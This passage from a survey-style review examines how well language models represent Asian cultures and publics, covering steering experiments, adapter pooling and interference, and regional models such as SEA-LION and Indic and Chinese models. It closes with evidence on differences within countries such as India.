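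The model also distinguishes the countries better than these features suggest. When the researchers removed country names from the statements, a simple classifier using the model's internal numbers scored 53 percent at identifying the country, compared with 4.5 percent for guessing. Its mistakes were often between neighbouring countries. So China seems to dominate what the model treats as common to the region, but the model has not merged the region into one culture.

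Khanuja and colleagues also used the features to steer the model. For each country, they took the difference between its average feature activity and that of the other 21 countries, and converted it into a direction v in the model's activation space. As the model wrote, they added αv to its activations h, where α sets the strength of the steering.

Without steering or any mention of a country, 60 percent of Gemma's replies to creative prompts most resembled the culture of the United States or the United Kingdom. This need not conflict with the finding about Japan, because a model may choose Japan when asked to pick a place but still give the hero a Western name such as Leo when asked for a story about a boy and his kite.

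The researchers compared steering the model with telling it "I am from" a given country. Two other language models judged which reply was more faithful to the culture. Steering won 48 percent of the comparisons and lost 24 percent, with the rest tied. It won 19 of 25 for Thailand and 15 of 25 each for South Korea and India. This suggests that the model has learned more about these countries than an ordinary prompt brings out.

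Steering towards Japan also made replies more like those for South Korea and China. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model represents related cultures similarly. Part of the effect comes from the method, because they measured resemblance with the same features they used for steering, and the three countries share many of those features. They steered only towards single countries, but steering towards "East Asia" with the shared features would probably move replies mostly towards China.

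The judges may also reward stereotypes. Asked to review an imaginary gadget for someone from India, the unsteered model invented a chai maker, which the judges scored 7 out of 10 for faithfulness to Indian culture. The steered model invented a divine flute "from the house of Lord Krishna", which scored 8, though an Indian Muslim or Christian might well have preferred the chai maker.

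## What happens when one model is trained on several cultures

The pooling identity limits any model that gives everyone the same answers. But a model can also learn something from one culture that helps it with another, and training experiments can show which effect is larger. Cross-cultural interference is a loss of fit with one culture caused by training the same model on others.

The most direct way to test pooling would be to train one model on data from several Asian countries and a separate model for each country, then compare them all on new questions. None of the studies described here does this. Some mix Asian data with data from other continents, and one trains separate models for three Asian countries but doesn't train a pooled model.

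### Adapters and joint training

Changing all of a model's parameters for every culture is expensive, so several of these studies use adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices. The model then multiplies its input by

W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, and together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3 percent as many. Training changes only B and A, so a developer can keep one copy of the model and switch between adapters for different countries.

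In the basic design, researchers train one adapter per culture and another on all the cultures together, then test each one on every culture. If the separate adapters have learned something specific to their cultures, each should do best on its own.

Joint training is pooling only when the examples do not say which culture they come from.

### One adapter for ten cultures

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures, including those of China, South Korea and Bangladesh. They tested how well the models recognised offensive texts in each culture's language. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which are high only if a model finds most of the offensive texts and wrongly flags few others. Both models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version has only been pretrained, and the instruction-tuned version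 is Meta's finished assistant.

| Texts | Base: no adapter | Base: own culture | Base: all ten | Tuned: no adapter | Tuned: own culture | Tuned: all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 17 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| Chinese | 33 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| Korean | 26 | 33 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 43 |
| Average of ten cultures | 24 | 27 | 27 | 30 | 28 | 35 |

The researchers conclude that combining cultures can help those with little data, such as Korean and Bengali, but could hurt others. The base model's results fit this conclusion, with Korean gaining four points and Chinese losing ten. But in the instruction-tuned model, Chinese gained ten points, and nine of the ten cultures did better with the combined adapter, while Greek did worse.

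Much of this gain may have little to do with culture. The combined adapter learned from all ten sets of answers, so it probably had far more examples than any of the separate adapters. Survey training also taught the models to reply in the required format. With separate adapters, the share of unusable replies from the instruction-tuned model fell from 21 to 11 percent, and the combined adapter's extra examples may have reduced it further.

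The separate adapters were also poorly specialized to their own cultures. In the instruction-tuned model, the adapter for Bangladesh had the lowest score of the ten on Bengali texts, and the one for South Korea came seventh on Korean texts. An adapter trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico scored highest in eight of the ten languages. A combined model that outscores adapters like these has not been shown to be better than a good model of each culture.

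Adilazuarda and colleagues measure specialisation with a distinctiveness score,

D = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ,

where n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's adapter on culture i's texts. D equals 1 if every adapter is the best for its own culture. It was 0.76 for the instruction-tuned Llama and rose to 0.89 when the researchers added rules and short stories about everyday etiquette to the training data. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it was 0.92 with survey data alone. But ten identical adapters would score a perfect 1, because they would all tie for best. A high score can therefore mean that training hardly changed the model. This may be true of Qwen, whose average F1 score was 49.1 without adapters and 48.5 with them.

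The combined adapter does seem to be a case of real pooling. In the training format printed in the paper, each survey example has a question and an answer but no country, so the adapter would see the same question with conflicting answers. The pooling identity implies that it should learn a compromise between them. The researchers did not check this by asking the model the survey questions again, and a test on offensive texts cannot show whether the model's stated values moved towards an average.

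Liwei Jiang and others adapted models using answers from people on one continent and tested them on people from another. Data from other continents generally improved the fit with people in Oceania. The experiment compared continents, so it does not show how well a continent's average represents its individual countries.

### Mixed evidence of interference

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, compared training on one culture with training on five, only some of them Asian. They did this first with the original survey answers and then with an expanded set that included rewordings by another language model. They repeated each experiment five times with different random starting points. These are the average F1 scores for the tests about Bangladesh, China and South Korea:

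| Test | Original data, one culture → five | Expanded data, one culture → five |
|---|---|---|
| Racism in Bengali texts | 51.9 → 53.1 | 51.5 → 51.0 |
| Threats in Bengali texts | 46.4 → 43.5 | 41.1 → 47.7 |
| Gender bias in Chinese texts | 8.2 → 8.5 | 17.0 → 35.5 |
| Spam in Chinese texts | 37.9 → 38.7 | 46.6 → 37.3 |
| Knowledge of Chinese culture | 42.5 → 44.0 | 47.6 → 53.3 |
| Knowledge of South Korean culture | 49.2 → 47.1 | 47.7 → 46.8 |

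Seven of the twelve scores rose and five fell, but many of the changes are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Even the large gain on gender bias is uncertain, because the scores typically varied by 12 to 15 points between runs. The clearest changes are the nine-point loss on Chinese spam and the gains of about six points on Bengali threats and knowledge of China.

The researchers say these results confirm that interference exists. Their Turkish results are better evidence for this, since joint training on the original data cut the score for detecting abusive language from 63 to 48. With the expanded data, though, that score rose slightly. Interference therefore seems to depend on the task and the training data as much as on the cultures involved.

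Zhang and colleagues propose keeping a separate adapter for each culture and having the model choose one after reading the text. It chose the right culture more than 95 percent of the time on most tests. Telling cultures apart is easier when each has its own language, so it would probably be harder to distinguish a Singaporean user from a Taiwanese one if both wrote in Chinese.

The researchers trained these adapters on new examples written to match each test. When they instead trained one model on all the examples, its scores dropped more than in the survey experiments. This is the paper's strongest evidence of interference, but the tasks also differed between cultures, so the drop may have come from mixing tasks rather than cultures. For instance, the Bengali examples were about racism and threats, while the Chinese ones were about gender bias and spam.

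*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model trained jointly on all the cultures outperformed separate models for most amounts of data. In its method, CultureSPA, the researchers ask a model survey-style questions with and without naming a culture, and use the differences between its answers to choose training examples. Joint training can have this advantage when the examples name the culture, because the model can learn what the cultures have in common and still give different answers for each.

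The choice of training examples also mattered. In the CultureSPA experiments, training on examples whose answers did not depend on whether the prompt named the culture improved fit only for places such as Canada, Britain and Australia, and significantly worsened it for Asian and African cultures. Training on a random selection improved fit across cultures. A developer could therefore worsen a model's fit to many Asian cultures by filtering the data, even if every example were labeled correctly.

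### Models aligned to China, Japan and South Korea

East Asia provides a stricter test, because a model for one country could plausibly serve its neighbours. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *CAReDiO*, had a language model write culture-specific questions and answers, then trained separate models for several countries on them. Their method prefers answers that are both representative of the target culture and distinctive. To judge the first, a panel of simulated people and experts scores each answer y to a question x by

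log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x),

which is how much the answer raises the estimated probability that culture c is the one in question. For the second, the method compares the answer with ones written for other cultures and rewards it for being different.

The researchers then tested each of the models for China, Japan and South Korea against all three publics, using questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. The table shows how often each model chose each public's most common answer. The last two rows are for the original model, Qwen 2.5 7B, before this training.

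| Model | Chinese public (%) | Japanese public (%) | South Korean public (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned to China | 53.9 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| Aligned to Japan | 45.3 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 51.2 |
| Aligned to South Korea | 45.2 | 45.5 | 52.5 | 47.7 |
| Original, no country named | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 51.2 |
| Original, country named in the prompt | 53.3 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

The model for China matched the Chinese public almost nine points better than the model for Japan or the model for South Korea did. Japan's model was also the best of the three for Japan, but it matched South Koreans 1.2 points better than South Korea's own model did. That difference is about seven questions, so chance could explain it. South Korea's model, however, matched the Japanese public nine points worse than Japan's did. "East Asian" is therefore a poor guide to which models can stand in for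 each other.

Yao and colleagues measure how specific a model is by subtracting its average score on the other two publics from its score on its target. By this measure, South Korea's model is the most specific, with a gap of 7.1 points, compared with 5.1 for Japan's and 3.7 for China's. But its gap is large because it does badly on China and Japan, and it is the only one of the three that another country's model beats on its own target. A developer choosing a model for users in Seoul would learn more from comparing the models' scores on the South Korean public.

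If each country uses its own model, the average score is 53.6 percent. Using the Chinese or Japanese model for every country lowers the average by a little over two points, and using the South Korean one lowers it by six. But naming the country in a prompt to the original model also gives 53.6 percent, so on these survey questions, three separately trained models had no advantage over one model that was told which country to answer for. For South Koreans, the original model did best when the prompt named no country.

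Training made more difference to open-ended replies. Another language model used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate replies to questions from real conversations. Compared with naming the country in the prompt, training raised the rating from 3.6 to 3.9 for China, from 3.1 to 3.8 for Japan and from 3.3 to 3.8 for South Korea.

These ratings may favour replies with overt cultural references. The study's human raters used a scale on which a reply that would suit any culture gets only 2 out of 5. When asked how to get on better with a boss, a model aligned to South Korea recommended gatherings such as "ddeokbokki nights", named after a dish of rice cakes. An instruction to be distinctive can also steer a model away from what neighbouring cultures share. For example, respect for elders does not distinguish South Korea from China, but it could still be relevant to a South Korean user's question.

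### Preferences from native speakers

Those models were trained on a language model's portrayal of each culture. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected preferences from people instead. Native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated nine language models' answers to 3,490 questions about food, manners, proverbs and other subjects. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question for DPO, which makes the preferred answer more likely. They then tested the resulting models on 150 new questions per culture, with GPT-4o scoring the replies from 1 to 10. Its scores correlated strongly with those of native speakers (0.93).

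| Model | Chinese, before → after | Arab, before → after | Japanese, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average score rose, though Mistral's hardly changed for Japanese culture. Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company, has the highest scores for Chinese culture, but it scores lower than Google's Gemma on Japanese culture both before and after training.

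Preference data on culturally relevant subjects can help a model more than a larger general dataset. Llama's score for Japanese culture rose from 2.63 to 3.11 after training on the Japanese part of *CARE*, which had 757 questions. When Llama was trained instead on a Japanese translation of a general preference dataset, with 12,900 pairs of answers, its score fell from 2.63 to 2.55. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) cites *CARE* in arguing that training on many languages does not automatically make a model competent in their cultures, and that developers often need native raters.

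Training on preferences cannot make up for everything a model has not learned. A version of Llama with further pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese scored 5.69 for Japanese culture before training on these preferences and 6.01 afterwards. Most of the improvement over the original model's 2.63 therefore came from the earlier training.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether training on a mix of cultures helps. They trained Llama on the same number of examples each time, either about the raters' own culture, about foreign cultures, or split evenly between the two. The even split gave the best local-culture score for both Chinese and Arab culture. They report that scores rose from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese culture and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arab culture, but the paper is inconsistent about whether these gains come from adding local examples or from mixing.

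The researchers mixed subjects rather than groups of raters, so this result does not establish that pooling helps. Chinese speakers rated the answers to Chinese-language questions, including those about Germany or the United States. The experiment shows that learning about other countries can help a model with Chinese culture. The researchers did not test what happens when a developer combines Chinese and Japanese people's conflicting preferences, or run the mixing test on Japanese.

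### Loss of spread within countries

A model can lose the differences between people in the same country even when it knows which country they live in. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this with World Values Survey answers from twelve countries, including Bangladesh, China and Indonesia. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, covering age, country, religion and general outlook, and the model had to predict that person's answer to one of six questions. Accuracy is the share of exact matches. Dispersion retention is

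σᵣ = σ(model) / σ(people),

the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers to the same question in the same country. A value of 1 means that the model keeps the full spread of opinion, and 0 means that it gives everyone in the country the same answer.

Ziaei followed Llama 3.1 70B through the stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training project. The Western group is Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the other group is the remaining seven countries.

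| Stage | Accuracy (%) | Retention, all | Retention, Western | Retention, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Final version, after reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, further trained on survey answers | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

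Supervised fine-tuning cut retention from 1.22 to 0.59 while barely improving accuracy. The pretrained model's 1.22 was not ideal either, because it means the model's answers varied more than people's. Even so, its answer distributions were the closest to people's of any model in the study, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.52, compared with 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning.

The model in the last row was trained on 100,000 survey answers to 15 other questions from all twelve countries. This raised accuracy by eight points and cut retention from 0.64 to 0.50. It also reduced the Wasserstein distance from 0.69 to 0.55, so the model's answers became closer to people's overall but also more uniform. Sampling from the model's probabilities, rather than always taking its top answer, changed fewer than 4 percent of the predictions and left retention almost the same.

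The results for the three Asian countries differ considerably. The table also shows the retention of an ideal predictor, which knows only what is in each profile and gives the average answer of people who share it:

| Country | Accuracy (%) | Retention after survey training | Retention of an ideal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.9 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| China | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Indonesia | 68.2 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
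| Britain | 53.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Nigeria | 60.9 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Indonesia has the highest accuracy of the twelve countries but one of the lower retention figures. A model can be accurate by giving everyone in a country the same answer to a question. A predictor that always gave each country's most common answer would be right 63 percent of the time, more often than any of the models, but its retention would be zero. The model keeps about twice as much of the spread in answers in China as in the other two Asian countries.

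The Asian figures look less alarming when compared with the ideal predictor's. People with identical profiles often give different answers, so even the best single guess for each profile loses most of the spread. The model keeps slightly more of the spread than these guesses do in Indonesia and much more in China, but in Nigeria it misses differences that could be predicted from the profiles.

The size of the loss also depends on the model and the training method. In the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, supervised training on the survey cut retention only from 0.73 to 0.68, and preference training cut it to 0.62. A third method, which rewarded each answer in proportion to how many people in the country had given it, cut retention to 0.21. Although this reward used the full distribution, a model maximises it by always giving the most common answer.

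Sending 5 percent of the questions to this smaller model, which had no survey training, restored some of the spread. On a subset of the predictions, retention rose from 0.30 to 0.51 for Bangladesh, from 0.29 to 0.53 for Indonesia and from 0.59 to 0.64 for China, while accuracy fell by about one or two points. Some of the added variety may be error, since the average Wasserstein distance improved only from 0.54 to 0.51.

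Ziaei trained on all twelve countries together, naming the country in each profile, and did not include single-country models for comparison. The experiment therefore cannot show whether joint training caused any of the loss of spread.

Simulating survey respondents is also a different task from assisting users. One of the six questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, although the average among Bangladeshis was 2.31. This is a poor simulation of opinion in Bangladesh, but most people would want an assistant to tell anyone who asked for advice that it is never justifiable. The lost variation matters more if a user asks what Bangladeshis think, or if someone in Jakarta wants help with a view that most Indonesians do not share.

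## Whether regional and national models represent their own publics

Asian governments, universities and companies have built dozens of language models, often because American models are weak in local languages and cultures. A locally built model's answers may still not match those of the public it serves, and a model built for a whole region can hide the differences among that region's publics, just as a foreign one can.

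### SEA-LION and "Southeast Asian" alignment

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, pretrained the first version of SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) from scratch and released it in December 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, 13 percent of its training data was in Southeast Asian languages, 64 percent was in English, and the rest was Chinese text and code.

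Later versions of SEA-LION adapt other companies' models. The developers' paper, *SEA-LION*, describes a third version in two forms, one based on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported the move to Qwen. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, describes this as replacing Llama with Qwen, a description that omits both Gemma and the original Singaporean model.

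The fourth version started from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had pretrained on 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 119 languages. Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and ran the evaluation. The extra training used about 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, or about 0.3 percent of the original training text.

AI Singapore's model card for version 4.5, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, last updated in May 2026, gives more detail about who shapes the answers. AI Singapore post-trained the model only by distillation and by merging several models' parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model to copy the probabilities that another gives to each next token, in this case a larger Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. AI Singapore names the dataset it used, but not the people who wrote the examples. It did not also train the model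 on Southeast Asians' choices between answers, so any human preferences in this version came mostly through Alibaba's models.

Version 4.5 has dedicated training in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Filipino, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The third version's eleven languages also included Khmer and Lao, the main languages of Cambodia and Laos. Both versions include Tamil, which is an official language of Singapore, as *SEA-LION* points out, and is also spoken in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The choice of languages probably reflects the needs of the country that pays for the model as well as those of the region, where people speak over 1,200 languages.

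In practice, "Southeast Asian" alignment mostly means competence in several of the region's languages. AI Singapore's evaluation covers translation, summarising, sentiment analysis, reasoning and similar skills, plus one test of cultural knowledge. Linguists and native speakers adapted the tests of conversation and instruction-following, but an OpenAI model judges the conversations. None of the listed tests compares the model's answers with the distribution of opinion in each country.

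That omission matters because the region's publics disagree so much, as Pew's figures on religion and same-sex marriage show. A prompt's language can help a model tell Indonesians from Vietnamese, but it helps less with Malaysians and Singaporeans, since a question in English or Malay could come from either country.

### Indian models and Indian opinion

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indic models, trained on Indian languages for Indian users, with six global models, including GPT-4o.

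They first placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map by asking each one the map's ten questions 100 times. With ordinary English prompts, every Indic model was farther from India than the United States is, so by this measure Americans' average answers were a better guide to Indians' average values than the models' answers were. With some other prompts, Sarvam-M, the largest Indic model, came closer to India than the United States is, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built on, was closer still.

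The test shows that the models miss the national average, but not that an American could predict what a particular Indian thinks. Most variation in values lies within countries, so many individual Indians would probably be further from India's point on the map than the United States is.

A second test used full answer distributions for 94 questions from Pew's global surveys on which Indians and Americans differ considerably. Similarity (Sim) is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence of the same name. A model's tilt is

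[Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] / [1 − Sim(India, US)].

The tilt is +1 if the model matches Indians exactly and −1 if it matches Americans exactly. Suppose the two countries have a similarity of 0.50, and a model has a similarity of 0.50 with India and 0.61 with the United States. Its tilt is (0.50 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.50), or −0.22. Sarvam-M's average tilt is also −0.22, which is further towards American opinion than Mistral 3.1's.

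Two other Indic models, Nanda and Krutrim-2, also leaned towards American opinion, while Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra had a tilt close to zero. A model equally unlike both publics also scores zero, so a score of zero does not show that a model represents both. Airavata and Gajendra did little better than random guessing on a separate test of etiquette, so their near-zero tilt may just reflect poor answers.

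One of the 94 questions asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 53 percent said it would be somewhat or very good, compared with 17 percent of Americans. Sarvam-M gave 98 percent of its probability to "very bad", an answer chosen by 17 percent of Indians and 63 percent of Americans. The model's response is closer to American opinion than to Indian opinion, but it matches neither. A user who asked this model what Indians think could get a badly wrong answer.

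Agarwal and colleagues also compared four Indic models with the models from which their developers started. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions about each culture that they answered correctly:

| Starting model → Indic model | Indian culture (%) | American culture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
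| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about Indian culture. There were 46 of them, so its gain and Sarvam-M's loss each amount to about one question. The largest change was on 29 questions about Indian etiquette, where Sarvam-M scored 35 percent and Mistral 3.1 scored 61 percent. For example, Sarvam-M accepted passing the salt with only the left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful.

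Some of these losses may have little to do with culture. The researchers tested the assistant version of each starting model, but Indic developers often start from a version without post-training. An Indic model could therefore score lower because its developers' post-training was weaker, even if it had lost no knowledge of India.

The researchers also had 115 Indians write short essays, some with suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Essays written with Sarvam-M's help were only slightly more similar to unaided essays than those written with GPT-4o's help (0.575 against 0.559). For public figures and food, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but its descriptions still used stock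 phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the cause is a shortage of text by Indians. The training data for Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, for instance, includes examples translated from English by machine. Such examples can teach a model Hindi but little about the people who speak it. The study used only one Indian language, Hindi, for its prompts and treated India as one public despite the country's large internal differences.

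### Chinese models and Chinese opinion

Chinese companies have far more money and data than the developers of most Indic models, but Chinese models show a similar pattern. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries. They used a 36-item questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are justifiable.

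The researchers standardised each person's and each model's ratings, then calculated how closely the two patterns matched. As with a correlation, 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. All 20 models were closer to Americans on the moral questionnaire. On the survey questions, the analysis without personas left out five models that refused to answer some items. The remaining models were also closer to Americans.

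The gap between a model's similarity to Americans and its similarity to Chinese people depended very little on whether the model was made in China. On the survey questions, the fitted gap was about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, the two groups of models did not clearly differ. Prompting in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese moved its answers only slightly towards those of Chinese people.

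The moral questionnaire seems to favour a public whose members answer alike, a weakness that resembles the problem with Mongolia's high score in an earlier comparison. Even the average of the Chinese participants' own ratings was slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to those of individual Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that the difference in favour of Americans was substantially larger for every model than for the Chinese average, so this effect explains only part of the result.

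The survey questions do not have this problem. In their answers, the models, like Americans, rate homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people do, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. DeepSeek-R1's results in Liu and colleagues' comparison of 66 publics are consistent with this.

The researchers could only speculate about causes. About half of the text on the web is in English, some Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models, and training a model to be "harmless" may push its ratings for care towards the high ratings Americans give.

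The Chinese government requires models to reflect "socialist core values", but a model that does so does not necessarily reflect the public's values. The study cannot show how well the models match the state's values, because the researchers left out the survey's questions about political regimes, which Chinese respondents had not answered. Official rules would probably have the most effect on the models' answers to those questions.

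These results are also relevant to SEA-LION, because two of the ten Chinese models were Qwen models. SEA-LION's switch from Llama to Qwen changed its supplier's nationality, but that change is a poor indicator of how much the model's values changed. The study did not compare any model with Southeast Asians.

### General, regional and country-tuned models

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026; Yao also led *CAReDiO*) makes the broadest comparison of different kinds of model. Its dataset, Re³Culture, covers 924 people: 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore. They completed two standard questionnaires about values and answered questions about concrete situations, such as whether to accept a classmate's exam notes when the classmate expects a favour in return.

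The researchers compared these people with three kinds of model:

| Kind | Models |
|---|---|
| General | Nine models from the GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Regional | LLM-jp and Swallow (Japan), EXAONE and A.X (South Korea), SEA-LION 4.5 (Singapore) |
| Country-tuned | 22 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B, each trained on one of six datasets for one of the four countries |

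For the main questionnaire, a group's score on each value is the importance it gives that value relative to its average across all ten values, which include security and tradition. The distance between two groups is the average difference between their scores.

No kind of model was best overall in the comparison. Telling models to answer as members of a culture improved the fit of all three kinds on this questionnaire, but a substantial gap remained between every kind and random samples of people from the same country. This instruction did not consistently help on the questions about concrete situations.

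However, the random samples had an advantage because each was partly compared with itself. Each sample contained 20 to 80 percent of a country's participants, and the researchers compared it with all of that country's participants. A test against a separate group of people would be fairer and would probably show a smaller gap.

The models were also closer to adults under 45 than to older ones, and the groups they simulated differed less from one another than real groups did. In Singapore, the models were closer to Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians, although small groups' values are also harder to measure precisely. In nearly all cases, they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued, so a model can match a country's public image of itself and still misrepresent many of its people.

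These differences within a country are large. On the same questionnaire, the average distance was 0.31 between demographic groups in one country and 0.35 between countries. Sampling error probably inflates the 0.31 figure, because the demographic groups are smaller than the national samples.

Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Re³Culture. The results therefore do not show whether SEA-LION represents Indonesians, Thais or Vietnamese.

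### The political and economic case

There are good reasons to build regional models even if they do not represent opinion any better, the clearest being language. The Carnegie Endowment study cites an early test in which ChatGPT correctly translated 19 of 30 sentences from English into Indonesian but none into Sundanese, another language spoken in Indonesia. Current models are much better, but commercial developers still have little reason to prioritise a language with few paying users. A public programme can do so, and neighbouring countries that share languages can share the work.

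Cost also favours a regional approach. Pretraining a large model is too expensive for most Southeast Asian institutions, so they usually fine-tune an existing one. Developers released 35 models for the region between 2020 and 2024. A fine-tuned model can also be cheap to run. The fourth version of SEA-LION works on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*.

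Control matters as well. Computer Weekly quoted Leslie Teo of AI Singapore as saying the region needs AI that is "open, affordable and locally relevant". *For Southeast Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, adds that it should be continuously available and politically accessible. An organisation that has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if a foreign supplier raises its prices or withdraws its service. AI Singapore pretrained the first SEA-LION itself partly to avoid copyrighted data, which is hard to do when building on someone else's model.

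Developers who fine-tune an existing model give up some of that control. All the region's models from 2020 to 2022 relied on American base models, while Qwen was the base for a quarter of the new ones in 2024. The Carnegie study warns that building on Qwen may add Chinese political filtering to existing Western biases. But having a choice of suppliers gives AI Singapore some bargaining power. It has changed base models more than once, and it can keep its datasets and tests when it does. Ho describes Singapore as a proving ground for American and Chinese AI companies.

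National models are the main alternative. Vietnam's PhoGPT and Malaysia's MaLLaM were trained from scratch on 102 billion and 90 billion tokens, respectively. Their developers could choose all the data, but each corpus is less than 0.3 percent the size of Qwen3's. A small country may have to choose between a model its own institutions fully control and a more capable one that carries over another country's data and preferences.

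### Separating origin from other causes

None of these studies isolates the effect of building a model in the place it serves. If GPT-5.6 Sol matched South Koreans better than EXAONE did, the reason could be its size, training data or post-training rather than where its developers work. The Indic models also differ in size, from 7 to 24 billion parameters, and in the base models they start from. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Krutrim-2 leans towards American opinion even though an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch, so a foreign base model may not be the only cause of that leaning.

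The country-tuned models in Re³Culture share a base model, but their training sets range from 222 to 2,060 examples and contain different kinds of data. Two of the six datasets include only each country's most common answer to each survey question, which removes disagreement from the training data. A poor result from these models would therefore not show that training on data from a country's own people fails.

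SEA-LION would allow a cleaner comparison. Version 4.5 and the Qwen model it started from can both be downloaded and have the same number of parameters. Researchers could ask both models the same survey questions and compare their answers with those of Indonesians, Thais and Vietnamese separately. This would show whether AI Singapore's training brought the model closer to each public's views. Version 4.5 learned from a larger Qwen model, so researchers would need a third version, trained on feedback from Southeast Asians, to test whether such feedback would add more.

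## What studies inside single Asian countries show

Replacing the label "Asian" with "Indian" or "Malaysian" separates countries but still groups together everyone within each one. Studies in India, Singapore, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Indonesia suggest that much of the problem of hidden differences recurs within countries, although some of the studies' headline figures overstate it.

### Five regions of India

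In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) built a test called INDICA to find out whether Indians share everyday knowledge about things like gifts, food and festivals. They recruited 25 people online, five each from the North, South, East, West and Centre, who had all lived in their region for most of their lives. Everyone answered the same 611 questions in their own words. A region's answer counted only if at least four of its five people gave it. For 515 of the questions, at least one region had such an answer.

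One question asked for the most common gift to new parents. The answer was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery and sweets in the Centre. Each of these answers comes from four or five people. Two regions counted as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice, so "jewellery" and "bangles" counted as different answers even though bangles are jewellery.

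All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they agreed on 52 of them (39.4 percent). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. Chance alone would probably not produce so little agreement. If 70 percent of people throughout India gave one answer to a question and 30 percent gave another, five groups that each reached a consensus would all reach the same one about 75 percent of the time.

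The strict matching rule probably explains part of the difference, and the choice of people may explain more. The same five people represent each region on every question, so if most of the southerners came from one state, the test would record that state's customs as southern. For games at harvest festivals, the southern answer was jallikattu, a bull-taming sport associated mainly with Tamil Nadu.

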